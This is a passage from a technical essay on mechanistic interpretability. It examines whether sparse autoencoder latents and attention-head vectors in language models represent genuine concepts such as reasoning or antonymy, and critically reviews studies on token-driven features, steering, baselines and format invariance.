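- **Causal use.** Changing it within its normal range changes how the model deals with French, and unrelated abilities stay much as they were.
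- **Reuse in new combinations.** The same representation contributes the same content to different tasks, and it combines with other representations in ways that the model did not simply memorise.
- **Standard of error.** There is some reason, independent of when the item happens to fire, to count certain activations as mistakes.

Many theorists would consider these six conditions too weak. The Open Encyclopedia's entry defines concepts as elements of deliberate conscious thought, and gives the example of English speakers, who hear a categorical difference between the sounds /r/ and /l/. Their representation of /r/ is selective, works for different voices, affects what they understand, recurs in words they have never heard and can be wrong when they mishear. It would plausibly meet all six conditions, but the entry does not count it as a concept, because people can hear an /r/ without a representation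 they can use in deliberate thought.

Robert Brandom would require a grasp of what follows from applying the concept. *What Frege asked Alex the Parrot* recounts his comparison of parrots with thermostats, which respond reliably to their surroundings but grasp no inferential connections. Donald Davidson held that believers need the concept of belief and an idea of objective truth, and that they can acquire these only by talking with others about a shared world. A language model's fluency doesn't automatically meet this requirement, since part of the dispute is whether the model talks *about* the world. Allen would add that the model must detect some of its own errors and learn from them.

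Others think the list is too strong. Researchers who work with animals often use "concept" for any response that generalises across a category, and by that standard the pigeons in the 1976 study had concepts. Prototype theorists would object to a strict reading of coverage. People themselves are slower and less accurate with penguins than with robins, so a feature's weaker response to unusual French should not count as a failure. The most serious objection comes from externalists, who hold that a concept's reference depends on its links to the world and not on how well the thinker sorts things. On their view, the man who believes he has "arthritis" in his thigh has the concept of arthritis, even though he fails the test of specificity.

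For a person, that verdict draws on much other evidence, such as his use of a public word and his willingness to accept correction from a doctor. Researchers who find an unlabelled latent lack such evidence. If the latent fires on muscle pain as well as arthritis, they need evidence from its causal use or training history before they can call its response to muscle pain an error. Otherwise, the safer conclusion is that the latent represents something broader than arthritis.

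## Testing whether a feature only follows particular words

Some language models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. These traces contain false starts, expressions of doubt and new attempts, and they use words such as "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively" far more often than textbook solutions do. Researchers looking for a model's representation of reasoning usually record its activations on such traces and on other text, then select the latents whose activations differ most between the two. A latent that fires only on the word "wait" will also differ, and it will separate the two sets perfectly if every trace contains the word and none of the other texts does. The comparison then can't distinguish this latent from one that represents changing one's mind.

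A common way of scoring texts makes this more likely. Researchers take a latent's highest activation anywhere in a text as its score for the whole text, so a single occurrence of the word is enough. If the word makes up a share r of the tokens in reasoning traces, and its occurrences are independent of each other, then a trace of T tokens contains it with probability

1 − (1 − r)ᵀ

If a word appears on average once in 100 tokens, a 500-token trace has a 99.3 per cent chance of containing it. A latent that activates only on that word would mark almost every trace as reasoning, even though it would be inactive on 99 per cent of the tokens.

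Distinguishing the two kinds of latent requires texts that contain the word without the content, or the content without the word. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple pair. "Please wait by the entrance" contains the word "wait", but nobody in it reconsiders anything. In the other text, a traveller finds the route blocked and suggests going back to try another, changing plan without using the word. A latent for backtracking should fire only on the traveller's sentence, and a latent for "wait" only on the other.

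### Three criteria and a list of candidates

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, built a systematic test on this idea. They call a latent a genuine reasoning feature only if it meets three criteria:

- **Reasoning specificity.** It fires reliably on text that involves reasoning and much less on other text.
- **Non-spurious correlation.** It does not fire on text without reasoning that merely contains phrases common in reasoning traces, such as "therefore".
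- **Semantic invariance.** It stays stable when a paraphrase changes the vocabulary and tone but leaves the reasoning intact.

None of these criteria concerns causal use or reuse. A latent that met all three would be a good detector of reasoning but might still not be a concept in the strong sense.

To find candidates, Ma and colleagues took reasoning traces from two datasets, one of hard mathematics problems and one of questions from many fields. For comparison they used the Pile, a large collection of general web text. They sampled 1,000 texts from each source, cut the inputs to 64 tokens and recorded each latent's highest activation on each piece. They then ranked the latents by Cohen's d, which expresses the difference between two averages in units of the spread within the groups:

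d = (m₁ − m₀) / s

s² = [(n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₀ − 1)s₀²] / (n₁ + n₀ − 2)

Here m₁ and m₀ are the latent's mean scores on reasoning and non-reasoning text, s₁ and s₀ are the standard deviations, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of texts. They did this for 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset, and kept the top 100 latents in each. The six models came from the Gemma and Llama families. One was a Llama model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's traces, and for it they used an SAE that Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues had trained for *I Have Covered All the Bases Here* (2026), a study that argues for reasoning features.

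In the 14 configurations that Ma and colleagues report most fully, the average d of the top 100 features ranged from 0.675 to 1.043. By convention 0.8 counts as large, but if the scores followed bell curves of equal width, even a d of 1.043 would mean that a random piece of reasoning outscored a random piece of web text only 77 per cent of the time. A d of 0.675 would mean 68 per cent. These figures are rough, because SAE activations are mostly zero and don't follow bell curves. Still, the typical candidate was only a moderately good detector, even before any tests designed to fool it. The shortness of the pieces may be partly responsible, since a word that appears on average once in 100 tokens turns up in only 47 per cent of 64-token pieces.

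The comparison also mixes reasoning with subject matter. Mathematics traces contain more mathematics than web text does, so latents for equations or the style of exam questions could enter the top 100 even if they have nothing to do with reasoning. Comparing each trace with a plain solution to the same problem would have removed much of the difference in subject matter.

### Injecting words into unrelated text

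Ma and colleagues next listed the tokens on which each candidate had the highest average activation, along with its strongest two-token and three-token sequences. They inserted a few of these into the non-reasoning texts and measured the candidate's activation again. They tried several methods: putting three top tokens at the front, scattering them through the text, replacing random words with them, inserting two pairs or one triple, and inserting tokens together with the words that usually come before them. For each candidate, they kept the largest Cohen's d that any method produced between the altered and unaltered texts.

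The table gives their four classes. The last column totals the results of the 14 configurations, and the same latent can appear in it twice if it made the top 100 on both reasoning datasets.

| Class | Effect of injection | Candidates (of 1,400) |
|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | d of at least 0.8, p < 0.01 | 614 (44%) |
| Partially token-driven | d from 0.5 to 0.8, p < 0.01 | 167 (12%) |
| Weakly token-driven | d from 0.2 to 0.5, p < 0.05 | 255 (18%) |
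| Context-dependent | d below 0.2, or p of 0.05 or more | 364 (26%) |

Depending on the configuration, between 45 and 90 per cent of candidates fell into one of the three token-driven classes. Ma and colleagues report this range in their abstract, and it includes small effects. Large effects alone account for 23 to 66 per cent. Because only the best result from half a dozen methods is kept, each candidate also has several chances to pass the lowest threshold by luck.

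The formula for d compares the rise in a latent's score with the spread of its scores on web text, with and without the injected words. If a latent is nearly always inactive on web text, a small but consistent rise can produce a large d. "Token-driven" therefore means that the words have a clear effect by themselves, though they may still activate the latent less than real reasoning does. Even so, scattering three words through an unrelated web page does not turn it into reasoning, so these latents fail the second criterion to some degree. The 44 per cent with large effects need further evidence before they can be labelled "reasoning".

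### Why sparsity may favour the cue

Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to expect this result. They treat the activations for a piece of reasoning as a sum,

h = av₁ + bg

where v₁ is the direction of a cue that is the same in every trace, such as "wait". The vector g contains everything that varies between traces with equivalent reasoning, such as the phrasing and the division into steps. They let g vary at random, and equally, over k − 1 other directions. The sparse code z then minimises

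‖h − Wz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the columns of W are the k directions, ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in z, and λ sets the penalty for activity.

Because the directions are perpendicular, the best code simply moves every coordinate towards zero by λ/2 and drops any coordinate smaller than that. The cue is a single large coordinate, so it survives with a small loss. The variable part has the same total size however many directions it covers, which means that each of its coordinates gets smaller as the number of directions grows. Eventually nearly all of them fall below the cut-off. The theorem states that the share of its squared length that survives is, on average, at most

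√(2/π) · exp(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b)

If a and b are both 1 and λ is 0.5, the cue keeps 75 per cent of its size. With the same values and a variable part that covers 100 directions, u is 2.5 and at most 1.4 per cent of the variable part's squared length survives. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for SAEs that keep only the K largest coordinates.

The proof assumes that the cue is the only thing the traces share. If the model had a stable direction for doubt that was active regardless of wording, that direction would behave like v₁, and the sparse code would keep it just as easily. The theorem therefore explains why an SAE would contain a latent for the cue if reasoning had no direction of its own, but it cannot show that reasoning has none. Ma and colleagues use it only to motivate their experiments.

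### The search for counterexamples

Some of the context-dependent candidates might have represented reasoning, or they might have followed patterns too long or too loose for injection to reproduce. Ma and colleagues therefore had another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, try to refute each candidate. They gave it the latent's top tokens, some reasoning samples that activated the latent strongly, and the latent's activation on every token of those samples. Gemini proposed a hypothesis about what the latent detects, then wrote text that contained the hypothesised pattern but no reasoning. It also paraphrased the latent's strongest reasoning samples, with instructions to preserve the meaning and change the wording.

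Let M be the latent's highest activation on the original reasoning samples. A text without reasoning counted as a false positive if it activated the latent above 0.5M. A paraphrase counted as a false negative if the latent stayed below 0.05M. Gemini had up to ten rounds and could stop early once it had three false positives and three false negatives. It then assessed the latent using all the evidence it had collected.

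Ma and colleagues tested up to 20 context-dependent candidates in each of the 14 configurations, 248 in total. Gemini classified none of them as genuine, with high confidence in 236 cases. Many of the candidates followed openings such as "Let's break down" and "I need to figure out", and others followed formal phrases such as "We are given". The share of high-confidence rejections was lowest for the DeepSeek-trained model on mathematics, at 14 of 20. Of the three main models, only this one was trained specifically to reason, so it was the most likely to contain an exception.

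### Could any concept pass?

A result of zero out of 248 is hard to interpret without knowing how often any latent passes the test. A counterexample counts only if the latent's activation rises above half its maximum on text without reasoning or almost vanishes on text with it, but the search needs only a few. If Gemini writes five texts without reasoning in each of ten rounds, and the latent has a 90 per cent chance of correctly staying below the threshold on each text, Gemini still has an 89 per cent chance of finding at least three false positives. These texts are also designed to cause errors, so the latent might make very few mistakes on ordinary text.

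Human concepts would also fail a search like this. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know that the ark was Noah's. The familiar words around the name keep them from noticing the error. Nobody concludes that they lack the concept of Noah, partly because they recognise the mistake as soon as someone points it out. A latent can't recognise its own mistake, but later layers may correct for it, and a test that measures only the latent's activation would not detect the correction.

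Some of the counterexamples may be correct activations. The phrase "Let's break down" makes a step-by-step explanation likely even when none has started. A latent that represents upcoming reasoning should activate there, just as a representation of French should be active when an English request asks for a French translation. Paraphrasing can also remove the process that a latent represents. If Gemini rewrites a trace full of false starts as a tidy derivation, it keeps the mathematics but removes the reconsidering, so a latent for doubt should stop activating. The paper's main text describes no separate check that the paraphrases still contain the mental process in question.

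The obvious remedy is a positive control, which runs the same procedure on a representation whose content researchers already know. OthelloGPT's representation of the board could serve as one. Anyone can compute which stones are "mine" after a given list of moves, and no single move determines the answer, so the representation should pass a suitably adapted version of the test. If it failed, the test would be too strict. Ma and colleagues report no positive control in their main text, and no appendix is devoted to one. Reporting each latent's error rate on a fixed set of difficult texts would also let readers compare latents, instead of learning only that all of them failed.

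Without such a control, the search supports only the modest conclusion that none of the 248 latents cleanly detects reasoning. Ma and colleagues accept that a latent might respond to both a cue and some aspect of reasoning, and that a model might spread its representation of reasoning over many latents. The injection results don't need this control because the injection experiment shows directly that the words have an effect.

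### Evidence in favour of reasoning features

Galichin and colleagues worked on the DeepSeek-trained Llama model and reached a much more favourable conclusion. They started from words. By comparing DeepSeek-R1's traces with reference solutions to the same problems, they found words that the traces use unusually often, and they chose ten that mark reasoning. They then gave each latent a score,

ReasonScore = p₁ · H^0.7 − p₀

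where p₁ is the latent's share of all SAE activation near those words, from two tokens before to three tokens after, and p₀ is its share elsewhere. H measures how evenly the latent's activation is spread over the ten words, from 0 if it occurs around only one to 1 if it is equal around all of them. A latent for "wait" alone has an H of 0 and cannot score above zero. The score thus excludes the simplest word detectors, but a latent that fires on any of the ten words would do very well.

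Galichin and colleagues examined the 200 highest-scoring of 65,536 latents by hand and kept 46 that seemed to match uncertainty, exploration or reflection. They steered the model with these latents while it solved problems, adding a latent's decoder vector at twice its maximum activation. Their abstract reports that amplifying such latents raised benchmark performance by 2.2 per cent and lengthened the reasoning by 20.5 per cent. Both figures come from MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, but from different latents. One raised accuracy from 93.2 to 95.4 per cent and lengthened the traces by about 5 per cent, while the other lengthened them by 20.5 per cent and raised accuracy by 0.8 points.

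A gain of 2.2 points on MATH-500 is 11 problems. Galichin and colleagues also used this benchmark to choose which latents to test further. Of the 46 they tried, nine improved accuracy by at least half a point, 29 made little difference and eight lowered it by up to 4 points. Picking the best latents on a benchmark and then measuring them on the same benchmark exaggerates the gain. The other two benchmarks do not have this problem, and at least six of the ten latents that went on to the full evaluation improved results on all three. The largest gain was on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, where accuracy rose from 53.3 to 66.7 per cent, or four more problems out of 30. Every latent was compared with the same unsteered result, so if that result was low by chance, all the gains would look larger than they were.

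The latent behind the AIME result slightly shortened the traces on all three benchmarks while improving accuracy. This counts against the simplest sceptical explanation, that these latents make the model write "wait" and so think for longer. But Galichin and colleagues compared steering only with no steering. They did not report, alongside these results, the effects of amplifying random latents or directly raising the probability of the ten words. Ma and colleagues object that a latent for "wait" could make the model produce the word, and the model's ordinary mechanisms would then do the reconsidering. The benchmark gains are evidence that the latents influence reasoning, but they don't settle whether the latents represent it.

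In their own small steering experiment, Ma and colleagues amplified three top candidate latents in Gemma-3-12B. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 37.9 per cent to 13.6, 20.2 and 33.3 per cent. In their abstract they call the changes "minimal", but two of these drops are not. The experiment used a different model and different latents from Galichin and colleagues' work, so it isn't a failed replication of their result.

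Galichin and colleagues have better evidence from a comparison of models. They trained an SAE on Llama-3.1-8B, the model before reasoning training, and then continued the SAE's training in stages, changing the text, the model or both. They counted one of the 46 latents as present if the new SAE had a vector with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On ordinary text, none was present for either the original model or the reasoning model. On reasoning traces, 4 per cent were present for the original model and 51 or 60 per cent for the reasoning model, depending on whether the text or the model was changed first. The original model was given traces with just as many "waits", so a plain word detector should have appeared at that stage.

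That is a real difficulty for the view that the latents only follow words, but it is not decisive. Training could have rotated the direction for a word until it no longer passed the 0.7 threshold, as Galichin and colleagues acknowledge. The published comparison also covers only the 200 high-scoring latents and the 46 chosen from them. If ordinary latents, such as those for cookery or geography, also reappear mainly when both the model and the text match the original SAE's, the pattern is not specific to reasoning.

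As a group, then, Galichin and colleagues' latents probably do more than detect single words. Ma and colleagues used the same SAE and layer but did not test this set. They selected latents by Cohen's d and don't say how many of the 46 were among their candidates. Running the injection test and the counterexample search on those 46 would be the most direct way to resolve the disagreement.

### Baselines with nothing to find

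Researchers who use probes met a similar problem earlier. A probe that predicts a word's part of speech from a model's activations may have memorised which words are nouns. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to detect this. They gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict those labels. The labels mean nothing, so the probe can succeed only by memorising words. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe with 97 per cent accuracy on parts of speech is much less informative if it also reaches 93 per cent on random labels.

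SAE latents are trained without labels, but selecting among them gives researchers a freedom similar to fitting a direction to labels. Even if latents were random directions, some would line up with the difference between reasoning traces and web text. Each Gemma-3 SAE that Ma and colleagues used has 16,384 latents, and the largest of that many random draws from a bell curve is typically about four standard deviations above the mean. A fair baseline would apply the same selection to latents that could not have learned anything.

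Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built baselines of this kind. Five of the six researchers had also worked on the reasoning features. They trained SAEs on real language models but set part of each SAE to random values. In one version they froze the decoder vectors, so training could change when a latent fired but not what it added to the reconstruction. In another they froze the encoder, which fixed the input pattern each latent responds to but not its activation threshold. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, they let the decoder vectors change but kept each one's cosine similarity to its random starting vector at 0.8 or higher.

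The soft-frozen SAEs did nearly as well as fully trained ones. Automatic labels predicted a latent's activity with an accuracy of 0.87 for the soft-frozen SAEs and 0.90 for the trained ones. Another test edits a fact by changing latents, such as moving Paris to Japan without changing the language its people speak. On this test, the soft-frozen SAEs scored 0.73 and the trained ones 0.72. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on the standard measures do not establish that an SAE has found meaningful features.

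That conclusion is right about the measures, but calling the soft-frozen SAEs "random" understates how much they could learn. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that point. Random vectors in a space this large have far smaller cosines with each other, so the soft-frozen latents had plenty of room to move towards real structure. The stricter baselines did worse. With a frozen encoder, only about 30 per cent of latents had labels that predicted their activity with more than 70 per cent accuracy, and the fact-editing score fell to 0.63. Yet when Korznikov and colleagues picked the best latent for each of a set of properties, such as a text's language or sentiment, the frozen encoder reached 0.65 accuracy, compared with 0.70 for the trained SAE and 0.50 for guessing. Anyone who picks the best latent for reasoning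 should therefore compare it with the best latent from a frozen encoder.

They also created artificial activations from 3,200 known features, so they could check the latents against the true features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, all four SAE designs explained 71 per cent of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, nearly all of them the most common ones. An SAE is therefore more likely to recover a frequent word than a rarer reasoning process that sometimes accompanies it.

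Other researchers have randomised the language model instead of the SAE. *The Signs Were Always There* (Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang, 2026) reports that SAEs trained on untrained transformers produce features that look similarly clean. An untrained transformer has learned nothing, but it still gives each token its own vector, and a latent can fire on that vector. If a supposed reasoning latent has an equally good counterpart in an untrained network, the latent is almost certainly following tokens.

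### The same word in different senses

Injection and paraphrase both change the words. With an ambiguous word, researchers can instead keep the word and change its meaning, as in the imagined experiment that plays the same infant's call to a vervet mother in different circumstances. A feature that detects the word "bat" responds equally whether the word refers to the animal or to cricket equipment, while a feature that represents animals should respond more strongly when it refers to the animal.

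Nalagatla and colleagues tried this using only the signs of a model's activations. For each of 175 concepts, such as animals or professions, they fed the model 50 example words one at a time. They kept the residual-stream coordinates whose sign best separated those words from the rest of the vocabulary. A new word's score for the concept is the share of those coordinates with the expected sign. They then put ambiguous words into sentences. Across four models, the word scored higher when used in the sense that fitted the concept in 69 to 83 per cent of cases. A score that depended only on the word's identity would have given about 50 per cent.

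With 40 to 70 cases per model, each figure is quite uncertain, but all four are above chance. The scores may still reflect the surrounding words rather than the sense of "bat", because sentences about the animal tend to mention caves and wings, and attention brings information about those words to the position of "bat". A sentence about a cricketer who left his bat in a cave would help to separate the two explanations. Nalagatla and colleagues also tested sign patterns rather than SAE latents, so their result shows that a model's activations distinguish senses, but not whether any particular latent does.

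### How many latents follow more than a surface rule

Wang and colleagues measured how common such latents are in a whole dictionary. They drew 1,000 latents at random from each SAE and looked at ten texts from different documents that strongly activated each latent. A latent passed if at least six of the ten texts shared a stable meaning or function and no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase or a punctuation pattern, was enough to explain its activity. In BatchTopK, a standard design that encodes one token at a time, 17.2 per cent of the latents passed. The share was 34.8 per cent in their own Mean-Chunk SAE, which averages the activations over a passage of 32 to 512 tokens before encoding them.

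The other 82.8 per cent of the BatchTopK latents don't all follow words, since latents with no discernible pattern also failed. The census is also far more lenient than Ma and colleagues' search, because it allows four exceptions in ten and nobody tries to construct counterexamples. It covers every subject, and a latent for medicine or football probably passes more easily than one for reasoning, because its content stays the same for whole paragraphs. The census excludes latents that follow fixed phrases, but not those that follow a long list of words. A latent that fires on any of 200 medical terms would look semantic, and averaging over a passage might favour such latents.

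Wang and colleagues tested this for backtracking by removing the cue words from the texts. The two token-level SAEs then detected less than 5 per cent of the backtracking, while Mean-Chunk detected 66 per cent. These recall figures don't account for false alarms, so they have to be read alongside the false-alarm rate, and a cue list may miss phrases that the SAE still uses. But the result makes it less likely that Ma and colleagues' paraphrase criterion is impossible to meet. The model's activations evidently contain information about backtracking that does not depend on the usual words, and SAEs that work one token at a time mostly fail to isolate it.

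## How invariance to format is measured

Paraphrasing a text changes its words but mostly keeps its form, so a harder test changes the form too. Someone who knows what an antonym is can continue "hot → cold, big → small, clean → ?", do the same in French, and pick the right answer from four options. If a language model has the concept of an antonym in the strong sense, it should represent the relation the same way each time. But activation vectors have thousands of coordinates and are never identical across formats, so researchers need to specify how similar the vectors must be and how to measure that similarity.

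### Exact invariance, graded invariance and equivariance

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, give a formal definition. Let X be the inputs that express a concept, T a set of changes to those inputs that leave the concept intact, and f the function that takes an input to the model's internal representation. The representation is invariant if

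f(t(x)) = f(x) for every t in T and every x in X

The strength of an invariance claim depends on which changes researchers tested. A representation may stay the same when a question is translated into French but change completely when the question becomes multiple choice. No experiment can test every possible change, so a claim of invariance is incomplete without a list of those tried. Researchers also have to judge which changes preserve the content. A multiple-choice question about antonyms requires the model to compare options and answer with a letter, so its activations should differ somewhat even if it represents the antonym relation in the same way as in other formats.

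The definition alone is also too easy to satisfy, because a component that produces the same vector for every text meets it perfectly. An invariant representation of antonyms is only interesting if it differs from the representation of synonyms or plurals, so any test of invariance must also test specificity.

Exact equality doesn't occur in practice, so researchers measure the degree of invariance, usually with the cosine between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. For the representations that Opiełka and colleagues found most stable, the average cosine was 0.8 between prompts about the same relation in different languages and 0.7 between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts.

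Exact invariance to each of two changes guarantees invariance to both at once, but graded invariance does not. Cosines of 0.8 and 0.7 correspond to angles of 37 and 46 degrees. If these angles added up, a French multiple-choice question would be 82 degrees from an open-ended English one, a cosine of only 0.13. Opiełka and colleagues used multiple choice only in English, so their results don't rule this out.

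Equivariance is a weaker property than invariance. The representation may change with the format, but it has to change in the same way for every content:

f(t(x)) = ρ(t) f(x)

Here ρ(t) is an operation on the representation, such as a rotation, that depends on the change of format and not on the concept. If switching from English to French rotates the antonym vector, it must rotate the plural vector in the same way. Invariance is the special case in which ρ(t) leaves the representation unchanged. Concept and format are still separable in an equivariant representation, because a later layer with information about the format could undo the rotation. For some purposes an equivariant representation is more useful than an invariant one because it retains the format, which the model needs when, for example, a French question should usually be answered in French.

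### Representational similarity analysis

The method that Opiełka and colleagues use to find invariant components comes from neuroscience. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares the relations among activity patterns in two systems rather than the patterns themselves, because nobody knows which neuron in one brain corresponds to which neuron in another, or to which unit in a computer model. For example, if a brain region responds similarly to a cat and a dog and differently to a chair, researchers can check whether a model does too without matching neurons to units. The review *Representational geometry* calls this the "representational dissimilarity trick".

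Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, divide the method into three steps. The researcher first records the response to each stimulus and computes how much every pair of responses differs, which gives a square table. The researcher then compares this table with another, which may come from a different brain region, a computer model or a hypothesis about which stimuli belong together. Finally, the researcher tests whether the match is better than chance, for example by shuffling the stimulus labels many times. Nili and colleagues recommend comparing tables by rank correlation, since a hypothesis usually predicts only which pairs should be more alike and not by how much.

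For a language model, the stimuli can be prompts and the response can be the output of one attention head. An attention layer has many heads, each of which brings in its own information from earlier tokens. The hypothesis is a table with a 1 for each pair of prompts that involve the same relation and a 0 for every other pair.

Suppose four prompts cover antonyms and plurals, each in an open-ended and a multiple-choice format. They form six pairs. The table gives invented cosines for two heads.

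| Pairs (two of each kind) | Hypothesis | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same relation, different format | 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Same format, different relation | 0 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Neither the same | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

Spearman's correlation replaces each number with its rank, gives tied numbers their average rank, and then computes an ordinary correlation on the ranks. For head A, the same-relation pairs each have the middle rank of 3.5, with the same-format pairs above them and the remaining pairs below, so the correlation with the hypothesis is 0. For head B, the same-relation pairs rank highest, at 5.5 each, and the correlation is 0.87. It is below 1 because the other four pairs are tied in the hypothesis, while head B's outputs are slightly more similar for the pairs with matching formats.

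The example also shows two limits of the method. Ranks ignore the size of the differences, so a head with cosines of 0.31, 0.30 and 0.10 would also score 0.87, although format affects its output almost as much as the relation does. A head can also score 0 even though part of its output is invariant. Adding a relation vector of length 1, identical in both formats, to a format vector of length 3 gives exactly head A's cosines if all the vectors are perpendicular to each other. The relation vector makes up only a tenth of the squared length, so the cosine mostly reflects the format vector. RSA therefore measures whether the relation or the format dominates a head's output. Finding a small invariant part requires a different method, such as a probe trained on one format and tested on another.

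### Function vectors and concept vectors

Language models can pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, an ability known as in-context learning. Two research groups found at about the same time that a compact vector can carry such a task. As *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) describes the procedure, researchers average each head's output over prompts with proper examples of the task. They then corrupt the examples, for instance by pairing "house" with "cold" and "eagle" with "small", so that the prompt no longer shows a consistent relation. They replace one head's output with its earlier average and record how far the probability of the correct answer rises:

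effect of head a = P(correct | corrupted prompt, a replaced) − P(correct | corrupted prompt)

The heads with the largest average effects are called function-vector heads, and the sum of their outputs is the function vector. Adding the antonym vector when the prompt is only "fast:" can make a model output "slow". Because function vectors also work on prompts that look quite different, many researchers have treated them as representations of the underlying concept.

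Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, tested invariance to format with seven relations: antonyms, synonyms, categories (apple → fruit), causes and effects (rain → wet), translation, past tenses and plurals. They put each relation into three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in French or Spanish, and multiple choice in English. They ran 50 prompts for each combination of relation and format, 1,050 in total, through two Llama and two Qwen models with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

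They built two vectors from each model in the same way, except for the choice of heads. The function vector used the heads with the largest average causal effects across all the formats. The other, which they call a concept vector, used the heads with the highest RSA scores for relation.

In Llama-3.1-70B, the function vectors behaved much like head A. Vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts, while vectors within one format type were almost identical, with an average cosine of 0.90. The multiple-choice prompts still grouped together when Opiełka and colleagues had the model answer with a word instead of a letter, so the form of the answer doesn't explain the result. The concept vectors, by contrast, grouped mainly by relation.

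Concept vectors still kept some trace of the format, however. Their average cosine within a type of format was 0.55, so they are "format-invariant" only in comparison with function vectors. Opiełka and colleagues had also found in 2025 that the invariance depends on how many examples the prompt contains. With one example, Llama-3.1-70B's concept vectors grouped by superficial similarity, and they grouped clearly by relation only with two or more.

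RSA scores from this design need some care. Spearman's correlation between a list of distinct values and a list of zeros and ones cannot reach 1. If a share p of the pairs are ones, the maximum is about

√(3p(1 − p))

In the 2026 experiment, 14.2 per cent of the pairs of prompts share a relation, so no head could score much above 0.60 for relation, and 0.5 would be an excellent result. The limit for question type (open-ended or multiple choice) is 0.86, so a head's two scores can't be compared directly, but different heads can be compared on the same score. Nili and colleagues prefer Kendall's τ_A to Spearman's rank correlation when some hypotheses predict ties and others don't, because Spearman's can favour the simple hypothesis over the true one.

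A head can also get a positive score without being invariant to format, because a third of the same-relation pairs share a format. A head that recognised each relation perfectly within each format, but gave unrelated outputs across formats, would score about 0.20 if all the other pairs were ordered randomly. Leaving out the same-format pairs would remove this contribution.

Opiełka and colleagues do not describe using a separate set of prompts to score the heads after selecting them. Their finding that concept vectors have higher relation scores than function vectors therefore results partly from how they chose the heads. Luck probably explains little of it, since each relation had 150 prompts and a head would have to separate all seven relations at once. It is less clear whether the same heads would group prompts about an eighth relation, or in a fourth format. The selection could also have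 missed more specialised heads because it favoured those that distinguish all seven relations. As they acknowledge, a head that represents only antonyms would score poorly.

### How separate the two sets of heads are

In each of the four models, the top five heads for causal effect and the top five for invariance had no heads in common. The top 20 lists shared between zero and four heads, depending on the model. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that different heads carry the two vectors, even though both sets of heads lie in similar layers.

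Heads with large causal effects are more likely than others to have high invariance scores, even though the very highest-ranked heads on one measure rarely rank highest on the other. In Llama-3.1-70B, which has 5,120 heads, the top 100 heads on each measure have six in common, while two random sets of 100 would share about two. The largest Qwen model has the same number of heads, and its top 100s share 13. In the two smaller models, the top 100s share 28 and 39 heads, compared with about 10 and 13 expected by chance.

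Researchers had usually measured causal effects within one format, which might favour heads tied to that format. Opiełka and colleagues therefore also inserted activations from one format into corrupted prompts in another. In Llama-3.1-70B, this again identified some of the function-vector heads and none of the top concept-vector heads. In the most effective case, inserting a head's French activations into an English prompt raised the probability of the correct answer by 0.41. Multiple-choice activations raised it by up to 0.23 in English open-ended prompts, but transfer in the opposite direction had almost no effect (0.02).

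The 0.23 is surprising if function vectors from the two formats have nothing in common. One possible explanation is that the heads' outputs resemble head A's, with a small invariant part and a large format-specific part, and later layers read the small part. Opiełka and colleagues argue that a shared linear representation should produce a higher cosine, but head A's cosine would be only 0.1 despite its small invariant part. They established that function vectors as a whole are not invariant, but not whether they contain an invariant component.

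### Steering with the two vectors

If a vector represents "antonym" independently of format, it should make a model produce English antonyms even when it was extracted from French or multiple-choice prompts. Opiełka and colleagues tested this with prompts that mix two tasks. Each prompt contains some English examples of one relation and some English-to-French translations, followed by a new word. Without intervention, the models tend to translate the new word. The researchers added a function or concept vector at the last token and measured the change in the probability of the answer that fits the English examples. They had extracted the vectors from other prompts.

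The paper reports the results for the word "salty" in detail. Before any intervention, Llama-3.1-70B gave 49 per cent probability to the start of the French *salé* and 2 per cent to "sweet". For each intervention, the table shows the token whose probability rose most and the size of the rise in percentage points.

| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English, open-ended | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
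| French, open-ended | "su", as in *sucré* +31 | "sweet" +54 |
| English, multiple choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The function vector from French prompts produced French antonyms, with "dou", as in *doux*, close behind at +27. The function vector from multiple-choice prompts mostly made the model open a bracket, as it would before choosing option (a) or (b). The concept vector led to "sweet" in every case.

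The other relations and models showed the same pattern less clearly. Function vectors usually had the larger effect when the formats matched, and concept vectors more often kept a positive effect when the formats differed. The researchers chose the steering strength and the number of heads based on average performance on antonyms across formats, so the "salty" example comes from the relation they used to tune the method.

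They also steered the model with vectors from different formats and compared the resulting full next-token probability distributions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The divergence was lower for concept vectors in all four models. But vectors that did nothing would also have a divergence of zero, and concept vectors generally have weaker effects, so those weaker effects may explain some of the consistency. The "salty" results are better evidence because the effects there are both large and consistent.

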